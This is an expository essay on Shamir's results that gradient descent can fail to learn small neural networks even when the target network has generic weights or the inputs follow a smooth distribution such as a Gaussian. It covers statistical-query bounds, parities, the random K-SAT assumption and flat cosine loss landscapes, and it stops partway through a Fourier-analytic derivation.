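# Shamir's hardness results for learning neural networks by gradient descent: natural targets and natural input distributions

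## What does it mean for gradient descent to learn a neural network?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This works well in practice on many problems, but there is little theory of when it must work, and most of the general theorems are negative. In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2018, first released in 2016), Shamir gave evidence that neither a reasonable assumption about the data nor one about the rule that labels the data is enough alone to guarantee success.

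### Networks, labels and loss

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron takes a vector x of d numbers, computes a weighted sum w·x + b using its weight vector w and offset b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, that function is [z]₊ = max{0, z}, so the output is zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of neurons in the largest layer. Shamir's networks are shallow, with depth 2 or 3.

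In a learning problem, inputs x are drawn from a distribution D, and a target function h gives each input its label y = h(x). The learner sees labelled examples but does not know h. Here, a small ReLU network can always compute or closely approximate h, and the labels contain no noise. A learner's failure therefore cannot be due to noisy labels or the lack of a good network.

The learner chooses a family of predictors f(v, x), for instance all networks with a certain layout, where v is the list of all the weights. It then looks for a v that makes the population loss small:

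F(v) = E[(f(v, x) − h(x))²].

This is the square loss, the expected squared error on a fresh input from D. Gradient descent starts at some v₁, often random, and applies the update

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − η∇F(vₜ),

where ∇F is the vector of partial derivatives of F and η is the step size. Since the learner does not know D, it cannot compute ∇F exactly and has to estimate it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws one random example, or a small batch, at each step and uses the gradient of the error on that example, which equals ∇F on average. Another option is to fix a training set and descend the average error over it.

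### Where the target enters the gradient

Write f for the current predictor. Expanding the square gives

F = E[f²] − 2E[f·h] + E[h²].

The first term depends only on the predictor. The last depends only on the target, so it is a constant as far as training is concerned. Predictor and target meet only in the middle term. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

∇F = 2E[(f − h)∇f] = 2E[f∇f] − 2E[h∇f],

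where ∇f lists the derivatives of the predictor's output with respect to each weight. Someone who knew the input distribution but had never seen a label could compute 2E[f∇f]. All the information about the target is in E[h∇f], a list of correlations, one for each weight. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, uses the same split to connect gradient descent with the query models described below.

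Gradient descent could fail when different targets produce nearly the same gradients. By the formula, the gradients for two targets h₁ and h₂ at the same weights differ by 2E[(h₁ − h₂)∇f], up to sign. If this difference is smaller than the error in the learner's gradient estimates at every point along the way, training can follow the same path for both targets and end at the same predictor. If h₁ and h₂ are far apart, that predictor must be wrong about at least one of them. With a very large family of targets that are hard to tell apart in this way, it will be wrong about nearly all of them.

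### What counts as learning

The standard definition of successful learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows a class of possible targets, receives random labelled examples, and must output a predictor with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The basic version requires this for every target in the class and every input distribution (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. For yes-or-no labels, the error is the probability of a wrong label; for real-valued networks, Shamir uses the expected squared error.

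A proper learner must return a member of the target class, while an improper learner may return any predictor that is quick to evaluate, which can make learning much easier. For example, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can properly learn logical formulas that are an OR of three ANDs, but an efficient algorithm can learn them if it may return an AND of many three-way ORs instead. For neural networks, the natural form of improper learning is to train a network larger than the target, which often makes training easier in practice. Both of Shamir's results allow improper learning, so the hardness does not come from requiring the learner to match the target's exact shape.

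The main obstacle is the time it takes to find a network that fits the data, rather than a lack of data. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) points out that the number of examples needed to learn a threshold network grows roughly in proportion to its number of connections. With that many examples, any network that fits them will probably predict well.

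### Statistical queries and parity functions

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) algorithm, a restricted kind of learner that resembles gradient descent. It submits a bounded function q(x, y) and a tolerance τ to an oracle instead of seeing individual examples. The oracle may return any number within τ of E[q(x, y)], even the least helpful one. Kearns wanted algorithms that still work when random errors flip some of the labels, and these averages can still be estimated from such data.

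Each coordinate of the population gradient is an expectation, so an approximate gradient is a set of answers to statistical queries (SQs). *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) cites a formal proof that SQ algorithms can implement any method that uses only approximate gradients. A learner with real data can estimate an expectation to within a tolerance τ by averaging on the order of 1/τ² examples. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore takes about a million examples, and a tolerance of 2⁻ᵈ takes about 4ᵈ, which is infeasible for even moderate d.

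Parity functions are the standard example of something these algorithms cannot learn. The inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits, and the target is a hidden set S of positions. The label is +1 if the bits of x in S contain an even number of ones, and −1 if the number is odd:

χ_S(x) = (−1)^(Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ).

There are 2ᵈ parity functions χ_S, and a small ReLU network can compute any of them. The value of χ_S(x) depends only on the number of ones x has in S, which is an integer between 0 and d. A zigzag function that alternates between +1 and −1 on these integers computes the parity with about d ReLU neurons. The parity also equals cos(π w·x), where w has a one at each position in S and zeros elsewhere, so it is a periodic function of a weighted sum. Functions of this form appear again in Shamir's second theorem.

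Parities are easy to learn from individual examples. If the label is recorded as a bit, 0 for even and 1 for odd, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown membership bits c₁, …, c_d of S. For example, suppose d = 3. If the input 100 has label 1, then c₁ = 1. If 010 has label 0, then c₂ = 0. If 111 has label 0, then c₁ + c₂ + c₃ must be even, so c₃ = 1 and the hidden set is {1, 3}. For larger d, Gaussian elimination solves the system in polynomial time, and a few more than d random examples are almost always enough. The method depends on exact labels. If random noise flips a constant fraction of them, the best algorithm Servedio reports takes time 2^(O(d/log d)).

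An SQ algorithm gets no such equations, and it fails because the parities are orthogonal. The product of two different parities χ_S and χ_T is again a parity, over the positions that belong to exactly one of S and T. Its average over random bit strings is zero, so E[χ_S·χ_T] = 0. Suppose the algorithm queries the correlation E[y·q(x)] between the labels and some function q with values in [−1, 1]. The parities form an orthonormal basis, so by Parseval's identity the squared correlations of q with all 2ᵈ of them add up to E[q²], which is at most 1. Hence q can have a correlation of size τ or more with at most 1/τ² parities. For all the others, the oracle may return zero.

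So one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and the learner needs roughly 2ᵈτ² queries. With d = 100 and τ = 1/1000, that is about 10²⁴. General queries do not help much, because with ±1 labels and a known input distribution, any query reduces to correlations of this kind plus terms that do not involve the target. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) shows more generally that for N mutually orthogonal functions, an SQ learner needs at least (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries of tolerance τ. This bound holds whether or not P equals NP, because it depends on how much information the queries provide rather than on computing time.

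The same calculation applies to E[h∇f]. For any one weight, let g be the derivative of the predictor's output with respect to it. Over all parities h, the squares of E[h·g] add up to E[g²], so their average is only E[g²]/2ᵈ. Unless the derivatives are enormous, the gradient for a random parity is almost exactly the gradient for any other. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* proves this concentration for arbitrary differentiable predictors. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives from this that full-batch gradient descent cannot learn the class of ReLU networks of width proportional to d in polynomially many steps. This result concerns the worst target in the class, and most of the others may still be easy to learn.

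An SQ lower bound is evidence that SGD fails, but proving it takes a further argument because each SGD step uses individual examples. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs.

### What was known before 2016

The older hardness results for networks came from halfspaces. A halfspace is the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary, w·x ≥ b, and an intersection of k halfspaces is the set of points that lie in all k. A depth-2 network with threshold neurons, which output 1 or 0 depending on the sign of their input, can compute this intersection with k neurons that each test one halfspace and one more that checks whether all k output 1. Livni and colleagues extend this to ReLU networks using the fact that [z]₊ − [z − 1]₊ equals a threshold whenever |z| ≥ 1. Two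 ReLU neurons can thus replace each threshold neuron when the inputs are bit strings and the weights are large enough. Any algorithm that learns small depth-2 networks would therefore also learn intersections of halfspaces.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov had shown that an efficient algorithm for learning intersections of halfspaces would break a cryptosystem. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt, so an eavesdropper can produce as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn that function, even improperly, she could read new messages. Klivans and Sherstov used a cryptosystem whose decryption function becomes an intersection of halfspaces after a change of features. So if a certain problem about short vectors in lattices is hard, no efficient algorithm learns intersections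 of d^δ halfspaces for any constant δ > 0.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, reduced the number of halfspaces to anything that grows faster than log d. They assumed that no efficient algorithm can reliably certify that random K-SAT formulas, which are long lists of random constraints on K true-or-false variables each, have no solution. Livni and colleagues had stated hardness for any number of neurons that grows with d, however slowly. Servedio recounts that an efficient algorithm soon refuted the assumption behind that version, and that Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi recovered the halfspace result in 2021 from a different assumption.

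It is unclear how far these results apply to networks trained in practice. The inputs in the cryptographic construction are encryptions of random messages, and the target's weights encode a secret key. Zhao remarks that this is nothing like a distribution of images or text. The theorems are also distribution-free. They show that an efficient algorithm must fail for some combination of target and inputs, but they do not show that learning is hard under any particular distribution chosen in advance.

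### Splitting the problem in two

A worst-case theorem of this kind shows that every efficient algorithm fails for some target h and input distribution D. It does not show which of the two causes the failure, so Shamir considered them separately.

Shamir calls an input distribution natural if it is smooth and non-degenerate, meaning that it has no sharp spikes and spreads over all directions of space, as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians does. A natural target is a network with generic weights, such as weight vectors that are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) or drawn at random. These definitions exclude encrypted messages as inputs and networks built around a secret key as targets.

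Earlier results gave some reason to hope that assuming either a natural target or a natural input distribution would help. On uniformly random bit strings, a known algorithm learns intersections of k halfspaces in time d^(O(log k/ε²)), which is polynomial when k and ε are constants. For arbitrary distributions, Servedio reports success only for halfspaces with small integer weights. As for targets, researchers had found networks with random weights easier to analyse and had proved some of them learnable under strong conditions.

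Parities show that fixing the input distribution is not always enough to make learning tractable, since SQ algorithms cannot learn them efficiently even on uniformly random bits. Shamir did not think this settled the matter, because real networks receive vectors of real numbers, and properties such as smoothness have no meaning on a set of bit strings. The difficulty might disappear with Gaussian inputs. He asked whether a suitable assumption on the target or the input distribution alone would make learning tractable for the methods people actually use.

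For natural targets, Shamir considered polynomial-time algorithms whose predictions on the data don't change when the inputs undergo an invertible linear transformation. He proved that, if the K-SAT assumption holds, no such algorithm can learn even one fixed network under all input distributions, when the network comes from a class of small ReLU networks with linearly independent weight vectors. For natural input distributions, he considered targets that are periodic functions of w*·x, where w* is a long vector in a random direction in high dimension. He proved that the population gradient is nearly the same whatever the direction of w*, so methods that rely on approximate gradients fail even on Gaussian inputs.

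## Why is a well-behaved target network not enough?

Shamir's theorem on natural targets is about networks that add up the outputs of n ReLU neurons and cut the total off at 1. Let w₁*, …, wₙ* be the weight vectors of these neurons, and let W* be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The target function is

h(x) = clip([w₁*·x]₊ + … + [wₙ*·x]₊), where clip(z) = min{1, max{0, z}}.

Since clip(z) = [z]₊ − [z − 1]₊, two more ReLU neurons can do the clipping, and h is a ReLU network of depth 3.

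The theorem, number 5 in the journal version of Shamir's paper, places three conditions on the target:

- the number of neurons n grows faster than log d as the input dimension d grows;
- the length of each weight vector is at most of order d;
- the weight vectors are linearly independent.

Linear independence means that the smallest singular value s of W*, the minimum length of W*u over unit vectors u, is greater than zero. Suppose that refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard, in a sense explained below. Then no linearly invariant algorithm that takes labelled examples of h and runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε can succeed for every error level ε and every distribution on inputs of length at most O(d√(dn))/min{1, s}. Success here means returning, with high probability, a predictor whose expected squared error is at most ε.

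The theorem applies to each such target separately. Once the target and the algorithm are fixed, the algorithm fails on some input distribution, which may differ between algorithms. Choosing the target's weights at random does not help, because n ≤ d random Gaussian vectors are linearly independent with probability 1.

### Why the theorem has to restrict the algorithm

If the target h is fixed in advance, an algorithm can learn it perfectly by ignoring the data and returning h. A hardness theorem about a single target therefore cannot hold for all algorithms. Shamir excludes this algorithm by considering only those whose predictions do not depend on the coordinate system used to describe the inputs.

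Suppose an algorithm returns a predictor f(Aᵀx), where the matrix A holds the first-layer weights and f is the rest of the network. Suppose we then run it again after replacing every training input xᵢ with Mxᵢ, for some matrix M, and keeping the labels the same. The algorithm is orthogonally invariant if, for every rotation or reflection M, it returns a predictor f(Bᵀx) with the same f and with BᵀMxᵢ = Aᵀxᵢ for every training input, so that its predictions on the training data don't change. It is linearly invariant if this holds for every invertible M, including maps that stretch or shear the inputs. For a randomized algorithm, Shamir requires the condition to hold for each fixed outcome of the random choices.

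The algorithm that always returns h is not linearly invariant, because it returns h both before and after the change of coordinates, and h(Mxᵢ) usually differs from h(xᵢ).

### Gradient descent, rotations and whitening

Plain gradient descent has the orthogonal invariance but not the linear one. For example, suppose a linear predictor w·x starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step on a single example (x, y). The gradient of (w·x − y)² at zero is −2yx, so a step of size η gives w = 2ηyx, and the new prediction on x is 2ηy‖x‖². Rotating the inputs leaves ‖x‖ and therefore the prediction unchanged, but doubling them multiplies the prediction by four.

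The same reasoning works for networks. For any single example, the gradient with respect to a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the input x. If these weight vectors start at zero, they therefore remain linear combinations of the training inputs, and the predictions on the data depend on the inputs only through their inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, which rotations and reflections preserve. A random Gaussian start also works, because rotating a Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution. The invariance then holds for the distribution of the predictions rather than for each random draw, which is enough for the proof below.

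Whitening the data first makes gradient descent linearly invariant (Shamir's Theorem 4). The m training inputs form the columns of a matrix X with singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and D is diagonal with positive entries. Multiplying the inputs by P = D⁻¹Uᵀ gives PX = Vᵀ. The rows of Vᵀ are orthonormal, so the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread. The algorithm trains on the whitened inputs and applies P to each new input before predicting.

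Suppose we first multiply all the inputs by an invertible matrix M. The rows of MX span the same space as the rows of X, so whitening MX gives another orthonormal basis of that space. An orthogonal matrix R relates any two such bases, so the two whitened data sets differ only by a rotation or reflection, and an orthogonally invariant algorithm makes the same predictions on both.

Theorem 5 therefore covers gradient descent and SGD on whitened data, and also Newton's method, which is linearly invariant without preprocessing. Shamir notes that whitening is a common heuristic and that popular techniques such as Adagrad and batch normalization approximate it. But the theorem does not cover these techniques in their usual forms, because they rescale coordinates one at a time, which does not cancel a general linear map.

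Whitening also discards information. If there are at most d training inputs and they are linearly independent, then V is a square orthogonal matrix, and the whitened inputs are perpendicular unit vectors whatever the original data looked like. An orthogonally invariant algorithm can then use only the labels.

### From halfspaces to clipped sums

The proof starts from the result of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz that, under the K-SAT assumption, intersections of more than about log d halfspaces are hard to learn, even if the inputs are bit strings and all weights and thresholds are integers of size at most of order d. Boosting, a standard technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one, gives the stronger result that on the worst distributions, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than random guessing.

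A clipped sum of ReLU neurons can represent such an intersection exactly. For example, take two-bit inputs and the halfspaces x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Their intersection contains the strings with exactly one 1. Now consider

[1 − x₁ − x₂]₊ + [x₁ + x₂ − 1]₊.

This is 0 for the strings 01 and 10, and 1 for 00 and 11. In general, if b and the entries of w and x are integers, then [b − w·x]₊ is 0 when w·x ≥ b and at least 1 otherwise. The clipped sum over all the halfspaces is therefore 0 inside their intersection and 1 outside it. The neurons in Shamir's target have no offsets, so he adds an input coordinate that always equals 1, and its weight serves as b.

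An algorithm that learns clipped sums would therefore also learn intersections of halfspaces. One would swap the labels 0 and 1, train, and round the predictions at 1/2. A rounded prediction is wrong only if the squared error before rounding is at least 1/4, so if the expected squared error is ε, at most a fraction 4ε of the inputs get the wrong label.

The weight vectors in this construction need not be linearly independent. In the two-bit example they are (−1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), which point in opposite directions. To make them independent, Shamir appends n zeros to every input and a different unit vector to each weight vector. The weight vectors in the example become (−1, −1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, −1, 0, 1). The network computes the same outputs because the new weights only multiply zeros. The smallest singular value of the padded weight matrix is always at least 1, and the dimension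 at most doubles.

So no efficient algorithm, invariant or not, learns every clipped sum with independent weight vectors under every input distribution. This result is still worst-case over targets and distributions together.

### Carrying every target to a single one

To get a result about a single target, fix W* and suppose that some efficient, linearly invariant algorithm learns it under every bounded input distribution. Take any other weight matrix W from the hard class and any distribution D on bit strings. Both matrices have independent columns, so one can extend each to an invertible d × d matrix by adding perpendicular unit vectors. There is then an invertible matrix M with W = MᵀW*, and hence

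Wᵀx = (W*)ᵀMx.

The target with weights W gives the same output at x as the fixed target gives at Mx.

In two dimensions, let W* be the identity matrix, so the fixed target is clip([x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊), and let W have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then M = Wᵀ, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁ + x₂). At x = (0.2, 0.3), the two neurons with weights W output 0.2 and 0.5, which sum to 0.7. M sends x to (0.2, 0.5), where the fixed target also outputs 0.7.

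Suppose we draw inputs xᵢ from D, label them using W, and run the algorithm on the pairs (Mxᵢ, yᵢ). These are correctly labelled examples of the fixed target, with inputs from a transformed distribution, so by assumption the algorithm succeeds. Linear invariance implies that it makes the same predictions when it receives the original pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), so it also learns the target W under D. Since W and D were arbitrary, it learns the whole hard class, which is impossible under the K-SAT assumption.

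This argument never requires computing M, which the learner could not do because M depends on the unknown W. Without invariance, the learner would have to transform the examples by M before running the algorithm. The algorithm that always returns the fixed target has this problem. In the example above, it correctly predicts 0.7 at Mx but wrongly predicts 0.5 at x.

Invariance only guarantees equal predictions on the training inputs. If BᵀMxᵢ = Aᵀxᵢ for all of them, the same equation holds for every linear combination of them, so the predictions can differ only on new inputs outside their span. Shamir's Lemma 13 shows that such inputs are rare. In a sequence of m + 1 random inputs, at most d can lie outside the span of the ones before them, because each of these adds a dimension. The last input is the least likely to do so, as it has the most predecessors, so its probability is at most d/(m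 + 1). With d = 100 and 99,999 training inputs, this is 0.1%. The target's values lie between 0 and 1, and clipping the predictions to the same range never increases their error, so inputs outside the span add at most about d/m to the expected loss. If the algorithm needs fewer than d/ε examples, one can give it more.

The bound on input length in Theorem 5 comes from M. A bit string, as a vector, has length at most √d, and M stretches vectors by a factor of at most O(d√n)/min{1, s}, so the bound is the product of the two. If the fixed target's weight vectors are almost linearly dependent, s is small and the theorem requires much longer inputs.

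### What the invariance assumption does

The theorem even covers the target clip([x₁]₊ + … + [xₙ]₊), whose weight vectors are the first n coordinate directions. A person might guess this function after looking at a few examples, but a linearly invariant algorithm can't take advantage of its simplicity. A change of coordinates turns it into any other target in the class, so if the algorithm could learn this target under all input distributions, it could learn the others too.

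I would therefore read Theorem 5 as a result about a kind of algorithm more than about a kind of network.

Generic weights do not help a linearly invariant algorithm, which treats all linear coordinate systems alike. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, call linear invariance a strong restriction and point out that standard gradient descent does not satisfy it. They proved hardness for randomly drawn weights without assuming linear invariance.

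### The random K-SAT assumption

Each constraint in a K-SAT formula is an OR of K out of N variables, each possibly negated, so it rules out one of the 2ᴷ settings of those variables. In a random formula, each constraint is chosen independently and uniformly at random. For K = 3, any given assignment satisfies a random constraint with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy all m constraints is 2ᴺ(7/8)ᵐ. When m is more than about 5.2N, this number goes to zero as N grows, so almost all such formulas have no solution.

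Proving that a particular formula has no solution is much harder. A refutation algorithm must answer "unsatisfiable" for almost all random formulas, but never for one that has a solution. The task gets easier as the number of constraints grows. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that for every exponent c there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with Nᶜ constraints.

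To connect this with learning, they treat a constraint as an input and an assignment as a target function that labels each constraint true or false. A formula with a solution then corresponds to a sample that some target fits perfectly. The other kind of sample has labels chosen by coin flips. A learner whose predictors can be described in at most b bits has only about 2ᵇ possible outputs. Each of these fits at least three quarters of m coin flips with probability at most 2^(−m/8), so when m is well above 8b, the learner almost certainly returns a predictor that fits fewer than three quarters of the labels. Running the learner and checking the fit would therefore distinguish the two kinds of sample.

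Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz convert random formulas into samples that are similarly hard to fit, and satisfiable formulas into samples that a small OR of ANDs fits exactly. Negating such an OR of ANDs gives an intersection of halfspaces, one for each AND. Since b can be any polynomial in N, the argument needs refutation to be hard for every power of N, which is why the assumption has that form.

Most of the evidence for the assumption is that known methods fail. The best algorithms in 2014 needed about N^(K/2) constraints. Chan and Xu (2026), in *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, report a matching lower bound for spectral methods and semidefinite programming, the techniques behind these algorithms. An algorithm that needed only N^(log K) constraints would be a large improvement but would not contradict the assumption. Resolution, a proof system that captures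 a large family of SAT algorithms, needs exponentially long refutations when there are slightly fewer than N^(K/2) constraints. *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs is Hard* (2025) cites lower bounds for many other proof systems.

A random assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᴷ of the constraints on average, and in a random formula with many constraints no assignment does much better. Johan Håstad showed that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish satisfiable formulas from all formulas in which the best assignment satisfies only about this fraction. His result concerns the worst case, and the K-SAT assumption is the stronger claim that random formulas are hard to distinguish from satisfiable ones. Nobody has derived this assumption from P ≠ NP, and the lower bounds for particular methods do not rule out a new method that would refute it.

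Some caution is still reasonable, given what happened to the assumption behind Livni and colleagues' version. That assumption covered many types of constraint that researchers had hardly studied. The K-SAT version uses only ORs, and Servedio describes it as considerably weaker and more standard. The 2016 version of Shamir's paper stated the theorem for any number of neurons that grows with d. The journal version requires more than log d neurons, in line with what Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved.

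### Does the assumption still stand?

As of late 2026, the K-SAT assumption still stands, although the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the same problem, has been disproved. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(δN) in the worst case, for some δ > 0. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, and Anthropic also found an algorithm that does so. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms count the solutions of a K-SAT formula, for any fixed K, in time 2^(O(N log log N/√log N)). Counting solutions also refutes formulas that have none, but this running time is far from polynomial, and the K-SAT assumption only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. The speed-up is also purely asymptotic. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extracted the constants from OpenAI's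 proof for formulas with a bounded number of constraints per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the number of variables and constraints has more than a billion binary digits.

Two other 2026 results on related problems leave the assumption intact. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the proof that random formulas switch abruptly from satisfiable to unsatisfiable at a fixed ratio of constraints to variables. This concerns whether solutions exist, and gives no way to certify that a particular formula has none. Chan and Xu found an efficient refutation algorithm for a quantum version of random 3-SAT, but it relies on constraints that do not commute, whereas ordinary constraints always do. Researchers also continue to build on the hardness of random K-SAT. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside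 One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) uses a version of the assumption that rules out even algorithms with help from an untrusted prover.

If someone refuted the assumption, Theorem 5 would probably still hold with a different number of neurons. Shamir's reduction only requires that intersections of halfspaces with moderate integer weights be hard to learn on bit strings. He notes that the older cryptographic result of Klivans and Sherstov would also work, with d^δ neurons and worse polynomial factors. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, lists several newer assumptions that imply hardness. One is that certain pseudorandom generators exist whose output bits each depend on only a few input bits, which gives hardness for any growing number of halfspaces. Vardi adds a result based on learning with errors, the problem of telling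 noisy linear equations from random ones, on which much of modern cryptography depends. If this problem takes nearly exponential time, intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn even when every weight is 0 or 1 and every threshold is 1.

It is less clear how much time learning takes. *On Learning vs. Refutation* observes that even the strongest plausible conjecture about random K-SAT gives at best a quasipolynomial lower bound, such as d^(log d), for learning ORs of ANDs. The known algorithms are much slower. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that learns intersections of even two arbitrary halfspaces in time 2^(o(d)), but its running time grows too fast with the number of halfspaces to help when there are more than log d of them. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives an algorithm that handles many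 halfspaces if the inputs keep some distance from every boundary. The intersections in Shamir's reduction have bit strings as inputs and integer weights of order d, which guarantee a relative distance of at least order d^(−3/2), so the algorithm learns them in time 2^(√d), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

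## Why is a well-behaved input distribution not enough?

In Shamir's theorem on natural input distributions, the difficulty comes from the target, a periodic function x ↦ ψ(w*·x). Here w* is an unknown vector and ψ has period 1, as cos(2πt) does. Shamir proves that the population gradient barely depends on the direction of w*, without using the K-SAT assumption or any invariance of the algorithm.

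Small networks can represent these targets. If ψ is a zigzag, a depth-2 ReLU network can compute it exactly on any bounded range with about one neuron per bend. For example, if the inputs are standard Gaussian and w* has length 10, then w*·x has standard deviation 10 and falls outside the range from −50 to 50 less than once in a million inputs. A zigzag with period 1 has 200 bends on that range, so about 200 neurons are enough. For cosines, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) note in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can closely approximate the target on any bounded region, with a width polynomial in the length of w*.

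### Fitting one cosine to another

Shamir begins with an example whose loss has an exact formula. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the target is cos(2πw*·x), and the predictor is cos(2πw·x) with adjustable w. This looks easier than training a network, since the predictor already has the same form as the target and training only has to find w*.

The formula follows from one fact about Gaussian inputs. For any fixed vector u,

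E[cos(2πu·x)] = exp(−2π²‖u‖²).

The longer u is, the more often the wave changes sign over the region where the inputs lie, and the more completely it averages out. Since cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, the mean of cos²(2πw·x) is ½ + ½exp(−8π²‖w‖²), and the same holds for w*. Since 2 cos α cos β = cos(α − β) + cos(α + β), the cross term is exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) + exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²). The loss is therefore

F(w) = 1 + ½exp(−8π²‖w‖²) + ½exp(−8π²‖w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²).

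Shamir plots this function in two dimensions for w* = (2, 2). The term ½exp(−8π²‖w*‖²) is then a negligible constant. The term with ‖w‖² is a hump of height ½ at the origin. The last two terms are wells of depth 1 at w* and −w*. Both points give the correct predictor because cosine is an even function. Everywhere else the loss is almost exactly 1. The table shows what happens as w moves from (2, 2) towards (4, 2).

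| Distance from w* | Loss | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 − 3·10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1 − 5·10⁻³⁵ | 4·10⁻³³ |

With exact gradients and a step size of 1, gradient descent would need about 3·10³⁰ steps to get from distance 2 into the well. On a real computer it would never move, because adding 4·10⁻³³ to a weight of 2 in standard double precision leaves the weight unchanged. Dividing the gradient by its length would make the steps longer, but Shamir points out that the learner would then need to know the gradient with unrealistic precision.

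On the plateau, the predictor and target are two nearly uncorrelated cosines. Each has a mean square of ½, so the loss is about 1. A predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of ½, so it does better than a cosine with the wrong w.

In two dimensions, a learner could get around the flatness by trying starting points on a fine grid, but this stops working in high dimension. Suppose w* has length 10 and a random direction in 100 dimensions. A starting point of the same length lies within distance 1 of w* or −w* with probability less than 10⁻⁹⁹, and even at distance 1 the gradient is only about 10⁻⁷.

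### A landscape without bad local minima

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, distinguish two properties of a loss surface that can make SGD fail. The surface can have many poor local minima, although they cite evidence that such minima are uncommon in high dimension or not very harmful. It can also be so flat that the noise in each step is much larger than the gradient. In the cosine example, the only local minima are w* and −w*, where the loss is zero, so the difficulty comes entirely from flatness.

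Shamir counts three critical points for w* = (2, 2), meaning points where the gradient is exactly zero: the maximum at the origin and the two minima. The closed form has two more. If w is perpendicular to w*, then w − w* and w + w* have the same length, and the gradient simplifies to

∇F(w) = 8π²w·[exp(−2π²(‖w‖² + ‖w*‖²)) − exp(−8π²‖w‖²)].

The bracket is zero when ‖w‖² = ‖w*‖²/3. With ‖w*‖² = 8, this gives two points at distance √(8/3) ≈ 1.63 from the origin, near (1.15, −1.15) and (−1.15, 1.15). Both are saddles, because the loss rises along the line perpendicular to w* and falls towards w* and −w*. Some such points must exist, because every path from one well to the other crosses that line, and the saddles are the lowest points on that line. They lie 1.5·exp(−64π²/3) ≈ 5·10⁻⁹² below the plateau. The count of three is therefore slightly off, but this doesn't affect the argument, because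 the saddles are not local minima and no algorithm could distinguish them from the rest of the plateau.

The extreme flatness depends on the smoothness of the Gaussian. In *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, Takhanov (2025) works out a one-dimensional example with inputs uniform on [0, 1]. The target is a sawtooth wave, and the learner adjusts the frequency of a cosine to make its correlation with the target as large or as small as possible. For a fast sawtooth, the correlation is again close to zero unless the learner's frequency is near a multiple of the target's. But it decays slowly, in ripples whose height is inversely proportional to the distance from the right frequency, because the uniform density stops abruptly at 0 and 1, which spreads the wave's spectrum to distant frequencies. At moderate frequencies, Takhanov saw training stagnate for many passes over the data and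 then reach a minimum within a few more.

### Fourier-concentrated densities

To extend the cosine example to other distributions, Shamir needs a condition that captures this kind of smoothness. He states it in terms of the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves:

φ̂(ξ) = ∫ φ(x) exp(−2πi ξ·x) dx.

The size of φ̂(ξ) measures the strength in φ of the wave that runs in the direction of ξ with ‖ξ‖ cycles per unit length. Broad, smooth functions consist mostly of low-frequency waves, so their transforms have most of their mass near the origin. A function with narrow spikes or jumps also contains high-frequency waves.

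Shamir writes the density of the inputs as φ², the square of a non-negative function φ. For any functions g and h, this gives

E[g(x)h(x)] = ∫ (gφ)(hφ) dx,

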